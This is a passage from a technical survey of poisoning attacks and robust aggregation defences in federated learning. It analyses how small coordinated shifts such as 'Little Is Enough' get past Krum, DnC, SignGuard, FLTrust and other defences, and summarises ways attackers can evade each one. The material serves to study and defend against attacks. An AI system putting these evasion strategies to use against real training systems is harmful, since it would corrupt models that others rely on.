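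The distances calculated earlier show what both methods do to a Little Is Enough shift with z just below 1. The example uses the same 51 workers, 10 of them malicious, and assumes that the differences between honest workers are independent across coordinates.

With buckets of two, about 8 of the 26 buckets contain one malicious and one honest update. The averages of these mixed buckets are close to each other because they contain less noise, so Krum selects one of them. The selected average has a shift half that of the original malicious update.

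Every honest update is closer to the 10 malicious copies than to any other honest update, so the 41 nearest updates used in mixing are itself, the 10 copies and 30 other honest updates. The 41 nearest to each malicious update also include the 10 copies, so every mixed update is shifted by 10/41 σ, or about 0.24σ.

| Aggregation rule | No preparation | Buckets of two | Nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
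| Krum | 1.00σ | 0.50σ | 0.24σ |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.31σ | 0.23σ | 0.24σ |

Neither method reduces the shift below the plain average's 0.20σ, but both undo most of the extra harm that the robust rules cause. If z is greater than 1, the 41 updates nearest to each honest update are the 41 honest ones. Mixing then replaces each honest update with the true honest average, and the robust rule only has to reject the 10 malicious updates.

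*Fixing by Mixing* reports that mixing combined with worker momentum did significantly better than earlier defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also reports that bucketing failed against current attacks, including Little Is Enough. This is compatible with the bucketing results, because bucketing can improve a rule and still leave a harmful shift, as it does for Krum in the table.

### SpectralKrum

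SpectralKrum, which Tripathi and colleagues presented in December 2025, uses past rounds to narrow the range in which an update looks ordinary. They argue that with heterogeneous data Krum may jump back and forth between groups of honest clients. In their view, coordinate-wise rules have little room to filter anything, because the honest values in each coordinate already vary so much. They expect the combined updates from successive rounds to lie close to a small number of directions, and use these directions to judge new updates:

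1. The server keeps its last 50 outputs and drops the longest and shortest tenth.
2. It finds the main directions in which the remaining outputs vary.
3. It runs Krum's selection on the clients' updates, using only their components along those directions.
4. Among the selected updates, it discards those with too large a component outside these directions, and averages the rest.

The default settings use 50 directions, but dropping two tenths of the outputs leaves 40, which can vary in at most 40 directions. According to the text, the server should then use the coordinate-wise median instead. But the two rules gave different accuracies, so the code presumably uses fewer than 50 directions, a detail missing from the description.

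The tests used a small convolutional network with about 10,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The 100 clients had very uneven mixes of classes, and the server sampled 10 clients per round. In the attack this paper calls "min-max", attackers send μ − cσ, which is the Little Is Enough formula and not the Min-Max attack described earlier. The table shows accuracy averaged over all rounds, with two attackers in the attack columns.

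| Aggregation rule | No attack | μ − cσ | False labels | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0% | 45.4% | 47.7% | 35.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 51.8% | 55.8% | 45.2% |
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 56.4% | 57.1% | 39.6% |
| Bulyan | 39.0% | 41.5% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| DnC variant | 51.6% | 50.9% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
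| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 48.7% | 39.0% | 49.7% |

Krum does as badly without an attack as with one, so its low accuracy comes from the differences between clients. This supports the diagnosis, but the results for the other rules support it less well. Tripathi and colleagues expected the geometric median to settle on a compromise that suits no client, but it had the highest accuracy in every column except the last.

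The shift μ − cσ did little damage to any rule. SpectralKrum scored 4 points higher under this attack than without it, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. The attack's strength is hard to judge without the value of c or a comparison with plain averaging.

SpectralKrum compares most favourably with the other rules under adaptive steering, in which the attacker imitates the directions of past updates. Even there, Multi-Krum and the DnC variant do slightly better, contrary to the claim in the paper's discussion that SpectralKrum matches or exceeds them. SpectralKrum took the server about 1.3 seconds per round, compared with 8 milliseconds for Multi-Krum.

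Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that their filter cannot detect false labels or μ − cσ, because those updates stay within the usual directions. A small shift may even pass more easily than an honest update, because it has no noise and so can have a smaller component outside those directions.

### How many phones can an attacker control?

The bucketing and SpectralKrum experiments gave the attacker a fifth of the participants. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider shares this large unrealistic for federated learning on phones. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million devices.

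They conclude that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients if it only corrupts training data, and 0.01% if it manipulates the updates directly, as Little Is Enough requires. Manipulating updates means breaking into each device and evading its security checks throughout training. At their estimate of $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million to buy, and 25% would cost more than $6 billion. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the company might reach a larger share, but would probably control the server as well.

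Their simulations used three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records). The table gives the best accuracy reached under plain averaging.

| Dataset | Clients | Sampled per round | No attack | False labels, 0.1% of clients | Manipulated updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
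| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. In a later section, manipulated updates lower accuracy on FEMNIST by only about 2 points and false labels by about 5, and the paper doesn't explain why these figures differ from the introduction's. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, 0.01% of the clients is a tenth of a client, so the simulation must have represented that share indirectly.

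Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in production, but this depends on how they measure accuracy. They report the highest accuracy from any round, which can come from before the attack. Against plain averaging, their attacker sends an enormous update, and they note that selecting a single such client stops all further learning. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% attackers, this happens in about one round in 200, so the model would be ruined in about 92% of the 500-round FEMNIST runs. A server that doesn't keep earlier versions would end up with a much less accurate model than the reported results suggest.

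The evidence for simple defences is stronger. The tests covered Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding, which shortens any update longer than a fixed limit. With a realistic share of attackers, every attack tested, including Little Is Enough, lowered accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. Even with 1% attackers, the loss was below 1 point in most settings. In a test over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% attackers, accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5 points under norm-bounding. The tests left out Krum because it reached only 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any attack, against 86.6% for plain averaging.

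Norm-bounding takes little more computation than averaging, and Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that it makes more elaborate rules unnecessary in production. It can't detect a small shift, since a Little Is Enough update with z below 1 is usually shorter than an honest one. It still works because it limits the size of very large updates and otherwise averages, which dilutes a small shift when attackers are rare.

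### How often a round contains enough attackers

Suppose the server samples 50 clients per round from a very large population. The binomial distribution gives the chance that the sample contains at least one, three or ten attackers.

| Attackers in the population | At least 1 | At least 3 | At least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1 in 51 million | practically never |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 1 in 53,000 | practically never |
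| 1% | 39.5% | 1.4% | 1 in 14 billion |
| 20% | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 56% |

The number of attackers needed in a round depends on the aggregation rule. In the earlier examples for the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, roughly ten in 50 clients were attackers. If 1% of all clients are attackers, a round of 50 almost never includes ten or more. If 20% are, more than half of all rounds do, and 29% of rounds include more than the 11 attackers that Bulyan allows for 50 clients.

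In the idealised calculation, Krum selects a malicious update with z = 0.9 even when it is the only one in the round. If 1% of participants were attackers, they would therefore control about 40% of rounds and shift the model by an average of 0.36σ per round. This is a larger shift than attackers achieve against plain averaging when they make up 20% of participants. If only 0.1% were attackers, the average shift would fall to 0.04σ. Real distances vary more than the calculation assumes, so Krum would probably choose an honest update in many of these rounds.

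With plain averaging and z = 1, attackers shift the average by 0.2σ if they make up 20% of participants, by 0.01σ if they make up 1%, and by 0.001σ if they make up 0.1%. The excess loss in the quadratic example is proportional to the square of this shift, so it is 40,000 times smaller with 0.1% attackers than with 20%.

### Replies to the production study

In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) answer the objection that real attackers can't send arbitrary updates. They prove that the lower bound of order δζ²/a holds even if corrupted workers follow the protocol and only their data are false. As in the example above, false data are enough to imitate an honest client with an unusual optimum. For a class of loss functions that includes the quadratic one, they also prove that worker momentum with the trimmed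 mean reaches this bound even when corrupted workers can send arbitrary updates. For these losses, protecting against arbitrary updates rather than only false data therefore increases the final error by at most a constant factor.

Corrupting all the data of some workers adds an error that depends on ζ², while corrupting the same fraction of every worker's data adds an error that depends on σ². When workers differ greatly, the attacker therefore does more harm by concentrating on a few of them than by spreading the corruption across all of them.

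This reply addresses what attackers can do but not how many there are, which is the subject of the production study's main objection. The lower bound itself supports that objection, because in the two-case example the unavoidable loss is about 250 times smaller at δ = 0.001 than at δ = 0.2.

Recent experiments still use large shares of attackers. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, every client takes part in every round, and Tripathi and colleagues placed up to three attackers among ten sampled clients. These settings are more plausible when a few organisations train a model together. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct manipulation unlikely in that case too, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. But if five hospitals train a model and an attacker breaks into one of them, the attacker controls 20% of the participants in every round.

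## Detecting small shifts by signals other than distance

When attackers control a fifth of the participants, as in the hospital example, plain averaging doesn't dilute a small shift enough and distances don't reveal it. Researchers have therefore looked for other traces of the shift in the updates, or have given the server more information for judging the updates.

### The error that no single-round rule can avoid

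Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any rule that sees only one round of updates must, in some cases, make a squared error of order δρ², where ρ² again limits the expected squared distance between two honest updates. Like the proof of their bound for rules without memory, this proof uses two cases that look identical to the server, and it needs only one coordinate. Suppose ρ = 1 and up to 10 of 50 workers may be Byzantine.

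- In one case, all workers are honest and their values are noisy. Each sends 2.24 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 0.22.
- In the other case, the honest workers always send 0, so the true mean is 0. Some Byzantine workers send 2.24, and they draw their number from the distribution that the first case would produce.

Either way, the server receives about five copies of 2.24 and 45 zeros, so its output is off by at least 0.11 in one of the two cases. The theorem gives the limit as δρ², which is 0.2 here, but its proof supports only a smaller constant. In the proof, the squared gap between the two means is δρ²/4 = 0.05, and a server that always outputs the midpoint has a squared error of 0.0125.

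With 5,000 workers, the server would receive about 500 copies of 2.24 and 4,500 zeros. The random error in an honest average would be ten times smaller, but the two cases would be just as hard to tell apart, because the attacker could control 1,000 workers. Adding workers helps only if the number of attackers doesn't grow with them.

The argument depends on honest noise being able to take any shape, including the lopsided one above. In that case, if 1% of the workers are Byzantine, they can force an error of about 0.035σ. If the noise is normally distributed, they can move the median by only 0.013σ.

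A server can also separate the two cases if it has more information, either from tracking each worker over many rounds or from honest data of its own. If it computed 44 gradients from its own data in the first of the two cases, at least one would equal 2.24 with 99% probability. Spectral filtering, sign statistics and duplicate checks add no such information. They rely on honest noise looking different from what the attackers send, so a well-informed attacker can try to remove the difference.

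### A direction that the attackers share

Honest errors point in unrelated directions, while colluding attackers all shift the same way. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr built a defence on this difference in the paper that introduced Min-Max. Their divide-and-conquer filter (DnC) works as follows:

1. The server picks a random subset of the coordinates and subtracts the average of all updates.
2. It finds the direction along which the remaining differences vary most.
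3. It scores each update by its squared component in that direction and discards the highest scores. The number it discards is proportional to m.
4. It repeats this with other subsets and averages the updates that survived every time.

The earlier model of i.i.d. noise shows when the filter finds the attackers. A model has far more parameters than there are workers, so the errors of any two honest workers are almost at right angles. The squared differences along a direction of pure honest noise therefore add up to about σ²d. Along the direction that separates malicious from honest updates, they add up to

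(m/n + z² · m(n − m)/n) · σ²d.

With 10 attackers among 51 workers this is (0.20 + 8.04z²)σ²d. The separating direction dominates once z exceeds 0.32, or in general once

z > 1/√m.

The limit is 1.00 for a single attacker, 0.58 for three and 0.20 for 24. More attackers therefore have to use a smaller shift to evade a spectral filter, although they can hide a larger one from the median or Krum. When the shift is below the limit, the filter picks a direction of noise among the honest updates. The malicious updates have almost no component in that direction, so the filter discards only honest updates, which raises the attackers' share of the updates that remain.

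Xu and colleagues happened to test DnC close to this limit, which is 0.32 for ten attackers. They set z = 0.3 for the Little Is Enough attack and trained on i.i.d. data with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. The table gives the best accuracy during training. AG-News is a set of news articles on four topics, and SignGuard is Xu and colleagues' own sign-based defence.

| Attack and aggregation rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG-News |
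|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain average | 99.2% | 89.5% | 93.2% | 89.4% |
| Little Is Enough, plain average | 84.5% | 79.8% | 55.9% | 79.3% |
| Little Is Enough, trimmed mean | 94.5% | 54.3% | 43.8% | 67.0% |
| Little Is Enough, Multi-Krum | 90.0% | 72.2% | 42.6% | 73.0% |
| Little Is Enough, Bulyan | 98.9% | 88.6% | 74.5% | 85.5% |
| Little Is Enough, DnC | 99.1% | 71.8% | 47.4% | 76.6% |
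| Min-Max, DnC | 99.0% | 88.4% | 52.9% | 88.5% |
| Little Is Enough, SignGuard | 99.2% | 89.3% | 92.9% | 89.3% |

As the limit predicts, DnC did worse than plain averaging against the small shift on Fashion-MNIST and AG-News but almost fully withstood Min-Max, whose shift corresponds to z ≈ 1. The other two columns fit the prediction less well, because DnC withstood both attacks on MNIST and neither on CIFAR-10. Real noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which moves the limit. Bulyan beat plain averaging in every column, which is also puzzling because the earlier calculation suggests that it should enlarge such a shift.

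An attacker who knows about the filter can keep the shift below the limit or use decoys. In an attack that Xu and colleagues call ByzMean, half of the malicious clients send a chosen vector, and the other half send whatever makes the average of all updates equal to that vector. The filter measures deviations from this average, so the first half's updates score zero and the honest updates score higher. Under this attack, the accuracy of a model trained with DnC on CIFAR-10 fell to 36.6%. The filter is also less reliable on heterogeneous data, because honest clients with similar data send updates that share a direction too. In the tests with heterogeneous data, DnC worked well against reversed gradients but poorly against the other attacks.

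### The balance of positive and negative signs

The Little Is Enough attack subtracts zσ_j from the mean μ_j in every coordinate, which turns many positive coordinates negative and no negative ones positive. Suppose μ_j is typically 0.3 times as large as the spread σ_j and equally often positive and negative. About half the coordinates of an honest update are then positive. In a malicious update with z = 0.3, only the coordinates with μ_j above 0.3σ_j stay positive, which is 16% of them if the ratios μ_j/σ_j are normally distributed. The honest share varies by only about 0.6 percentage points in a sample of 8,000 independent coordinates, so the difference is easy to detect. Counting signs can therefore expose a malicious update even when it is closer to the average than an honest one.

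SignGuard combines this signal with a check on length:

1. The server keeps the updates whose length is between 0.1 and 3 times the median length.
2. Separately, it picks a random 10% of the coordinates and calculates each update's shares of positive, negative and zero values.
3. It groups the updates by these shares with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself, and keeps the largest group.
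4. It takes the updates that passed both checks, shortens any that exceed the median length, and averages them.

The server doesn't need to know m, but the honest updates must form the largest group. In the CIFAR-10 test, SignGuard blocked all the malicious updates and accepted 95% of the honest ones. A separate test of its parts used the variant SignGuard-Sim, which also compares directions. Under Little Is Enough, most of the protection came from the signs, since clustering alone gave 88.2%, while the length check alone gave 56.7%, about the same as no defence.

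This success depends on the attackers shifting every coordinate the same way. If they shifted half the coordinates up and half down, and kept the same pattern every round, the signs would stay balanced. The distances would be the same and the shift would still accumulate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that sign shares can miss an attack whose sign statistics are similar to those of honest updates, and they leave the case of attackers who know the defence to future work.

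In ResNet-18, about as many gradient coordinates are positive as negative, so reversing an update hardly changes the share of each sign. When Xu and colleagues tested this attack, SignGuard let through 39% of the malicious updates and discarded 31% of the honest ones, although accuracy still reached 88.6%. SignGuard-Sim let through 10% of the malicious updates, but it relies on cosine similarity, which they found unreliable against the Little Is Enough attack.

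Balancing the signs may weaken the attack. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack on Multi-Krum, a direction with mixed signs did serious damage, but less than half as much as a shift of −σ_j in every coordinate.

### Identical and nearly identical updates

Colluding attackers often send the same vector, which helps them against Krum but is also suspicious, because two honest workers with different mini-batches almost never send the same update. Xu and colleagues remark that if all malicious clients send the same vector, sorting the updates into two clusters is enough to find them.

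Because attackers can easily avoid exact copies, the server would have to look for pairs that are merely too close. Let each attacker add its own noise with standard deviation sσ in every coordinate. The squared distances become

- 2s²σ²d between two malicious updates,
- (1 + s² + z²)σ²d between a malicious and an honest one,
- 2σ²d between two honest ones, as before.

Pairs of malicious updates look ordinary only if s is close to 1. But the malicious updates are then further from the honest updates than the honest updates are from each other, so an ordinary distance test starts to work. If the server rejects pairs whose squared distance is less than half the usual value, the attackers need s² to be at least 0.5, which limits the shift to z = 0.71. If it rejects pairs more than 5% below the usual value, z can be at most 0.22.

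The added noise also helps a spectral filter find the attackers. The filter's limit falls from 1/√m to √((1 − s²)/m), or from 0.32 to 0.22 for ten attackers and s² = 0.5. The two checks therefore work well together, at least in this idealised model.

The server can be stricter when the distances between honest clients vary less. These distances vary by less than 1% in the idealised MNIST network, but they probably vary much more in real networks, and honest clients with similar data may also be close to each other. This method cannot detect a lone attacker, because it relies on finding copies.

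### Comparison with trusted data

A server with its own clean data can use it to compute a reference update that attackers can't influence. FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2020, weights each client's update by the cosine of the angle between it and the reference update, or by zero if the cosine is negative. The server also rescales each client's update to the length of the reference update before averaging.

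This removes reversed gradients, which helps to explain why FLTrust came first in the FLPoison benchmark. FLTrust is much less effective against a sideways shift. Suppose again that the gradient is half as long as the noise, and that 10 of 51 workers attack with z = 0.3. An honest update is 1.12σ√d long and a malicious one only 0.58σ√d, because the malicious update contains no noise. On average, both have the same inner product with the server's update, so the malicious update has a cosine 1.9 times as large and gets 1.9 times the weight. If the server's update is as long as an honest one, rescaling then lengthens the malicious update by the same factor. Relative to the gradient, the resulting shift is about 2.4 times as large as under plain averaging. A larger trusted dataset doesn't correct this, because it raises both cosines by the same factor.

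The server can also test each client's model directly. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server calculates the loss of every submitted model on trusted data that the server holds, splits the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages the low-loss group. The method needs only one honest client, and the server doesn't need to know m, the number of malicious clients.

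Their guarantee rests on comparing measured losses. Suppose the server adopts only the model with the lowest measured loss, and each measurement is off by at most ε. The adopted model's measured loss is no higher than any honest model's, so its true loss exceeds the average true loss of the honest models by at most 2ε, whatever the attackers send. However, the comparison is with individual honest models, which are noisier than the model obtained by averaging them, and a small excess loss can recur in every round.

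Kritharakis and colleagues tested the method with 10 clients, 5 of them malicious from round 15 onwards. The malicious clients reversed their updates, used false labels or added noise. When they reversed their updates on CIFAR-10, the method's accuracy was 65.5%, close to the 67.0% without an attack, while plain averaging fell to 1.9%. The researchers assume that malicious clients act independently, so they didn't test Little Is Enough. Their server also had an unusually large amount of data, with about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for calculating losses, as many as each client had for training.

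We can check whether a loss test would notice a small shift by using the earlier quadratic example with z = 0.3, σ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 0.1 and 10 attackers among 51 workers.

- At the optimum, each honest worker's model is slightly off because of sampling noise. The malicious model is off by only 0.3 times as much, so its excess loss is about 11 times *smaller*. The low-loss group could then consist entirely of attackers.
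- Once the model has drifted, an honest update brings it back and a malicious one pushes it further away. From a drift of about 0.15 onwards, the malicious model has the higher loss.

Without a defence, the drift would reach 0.59. The loss test can't prevent the attack from starting, but it could stop the drift at about a quarter of that distance and reduce the excess loss to around 7%. This requires the server to measure very small differences in loss.

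### How well a model separates the classes

An accuracy test is too coarse when the server has little trusted data. With ten images, for example, accuracy can change only in steps of 10 percentage points. *FedGraM* proposes a finer measure that needs one example per class. The server runs these examples through all but the final layers of each client's model to get a vector, called an embedding, for each example. It scales the embeddings to length 1 and puts the cosine of the angle between each pair in a table called the Gram matrix. A model that separates the classes well produces embeddings at wide angles, so the cosines are small.

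The score is the Euclidean length of the whole table. With ten classes, it is √10 ≈ 3.2 if all the embeddings are at right angles to each other, and 10 if they are all identical. The server discards the 30% of models with the highest scores and averages the rest.

The main tests used the 500-client set-up described earlier, with 10% of the clients malicious. The table shows the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Little Is Enough attack as the mix of classes becomes more uneven.

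| Defence | Nearly even | Uneven | Very uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 67.6% | 66.7% | 60.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 57.6% | 57.3% | 43.8% |
| Geometric median | 70.5% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| FLTrust | 42.2% | 39.4% | 27.2% |
| Error-rate filter | 68.9% | 67.9% | 62.5% |
| FedRoLa | 74.5% | 74.3% | 70.2% |
| FedGraM | 73.6% | 72.5% | 70.4% |

The error-rate filter removes models that increase the number of mistakes on the server's data. It beat plain averaging by only one or two points, which supports the calculation that a single round of a small shift barely affects such tests. FedRoLa compares directions separately in the most sensitive layers of the network and, without trusted data, did about as well as FedGraM. FLTrust did badly, but its accuracy was equally low under false labels (34.7% in the middle column), so its problem in these tests was not specific to Little Is Enough.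 The server may have had too little data.

FedGraM's accuracy hardly changed when the share of malicious clients rose from 5% to 15%, while the trimmed mean's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 48.8%. What FedGraM's score detects is less clear. The paper calculates the shift size, z, from the numbers of clients and attackers, which gives only about 0.1 in this setting. A malicious model is then almost exactly the average of the honest ones, so its high score may reflect a difference between averaged and individually trained models rather than poor quality. An attacker could remove such a difference and keep the shift.

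*FedGraM* also tests attackers who know the defence and train their models to push all embeddings apart, even those of examples from the same class. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22.0% when classes were distributed nearly evenly. Accuracy recovered to 72.3% when the server applied a trimmed mean to the models that passed the filter, because the attack changes the parameters a great deal. The trimmed mean is weak against small shifts, so this recovery is little evidence of how the defence would perform against attackers who separate the embeddings while keeping every parameter within the spread of the honest models.

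The trusted examples must also cover all the classes. When the server had examples of only some classes, FedGraM failed against Min-Sum on all three datasets tested.

### Summary statistics of each update

TinyGuard, a defence by Mahdavi and colleagues, discards clients whose summary statistics are too far from the median. The statistics include three measures of length, each layer's share of the total length, the mean, variance and skewness of the coordinates, the share of values near zero, and the share of the total contributed by the largest values. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of clients, while Krum has to compare every pair.

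The malicious update in A Little Is Enough should be visible in several of these numbers. When the gradient is small, almost all the update's coordinates have the same sign, so their mean is far from zero. The update also carries no sampling noise, so it is shorter than an honest one when z is well below 1. It is harder to predict whether TinyGuard would detect it, because TinyGuard adds up the squared differences of all the numbers without first putting them on a common scale. An unusual mean may therefore add very little to the total compared with ordinary variation in length.

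None of the attacks in the accuracy tests mentioned earlier imitates the honest spread. Detection precision was about 0.80, so roughly one in five of the clients that TinyGuard flagged was honest. Mahdavi and colleagues also report that attackers who know the defence can't both evade it and do effective damage. That is a strong claim for such simple statistics, because a shift with mixed signs leaves the mean and skewness unchanged, and adding individual noise to each malicious update can make up the missing length. The attackers' updates would still agree with one another, but statistics calculated separately for each client can't show that agreement.

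### Checking answers by repeating the computation

DRACO, the redundant scheme by Chen, Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier, does not need to judge outliers. Honest workers that run the same calculation on the same data get the same result. With no sampling noise between them to hide a shift, a deviation of 0.001σ is as easy to detect as one of 1,000σ.

In its simplest form, DRACO gives each batch to 2m + 1 workers and accepts the majority answer. At most m of them are Byzantine, so the majority answer is always correct and the server recovers the exact gradient. The single-round limit of order δρ² doesn't apply, because honest workers given the same batch should return the same answer. This redundancy adds computation, since protection against 10 attackers requires 21 workers to process every batch.

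DETOX (Rajput, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses smaller groups and passes each group's majority answer to an ordinary robust rule. If 10 of 51 workers are attackers and the workers are randomly split into groups of three, attackers have a majority in any given group with probability 9.4%, so they control 1.6 of the 17 groups on average. Redundancy thus roughly halves their share, from 20% of workers to 9.4% of groups. If each group also processes three times as much data as a single worker did, the spread between groups is √3 times smaller. At z = 1, the shift under plain averaging falls from 0.20σ to about 0.05σ. Some shift remains because a group with an attacker majority can still send a slightly shifted answer to the second stage.

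Both schemes need honest results to match exactly, which takes some care because different processors may round numbers differently. They also need a server that can decide who processes which data. That is possible in a data centre but, as Karimireddy and colleagues point out, not in federated learning, where the data stay with the clients.

### What each defence assumes

| Defence | What the server needs | What must be true | How a small shift can get through |
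|---|---|---|---|
| DnC | an upper limit on m | the shift exceeds honest variation in every direction | stay below 1/√m, or use decoys |
| SignGuard | only the updates | honest updates form the largest cluster, and the attack upsets the signs | shift equal numbers of coordinates up and down |
| Duplicate check | only the updates | honest updates are never nearly alike | add individual noise |
| FLTrust | a clean dataset | harmful updates point away from the server's | shift sideways |
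| Loss-based clustering | enough clean data to measure small differences in loss | clients' data resemble the server's | do too little harm per round |
| FedGraM | one clean example per class | malicious models separate classes worse, and make up at most 30% | keep the embeddings apart |
| TinyGuard | only the updates | honest updates have similar statistics | match those statistics |
| DRACO | control over the data, and 2m + 1 times the computation | equal calculations give equal results | impossible up to m attackers |
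| DETOX | control over the data, and some extra computation | attackers capture few groups | shift the answer of a captured group |

Privacy limits the choice further. Every defence in the table has to inspect individual updates, except DRACO and DETOX, which already can't be used when data is private. But an update can reveal something about the client's data, so many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, centered clipping is compatible with such a protocol, but it doesn't detect small shifts.
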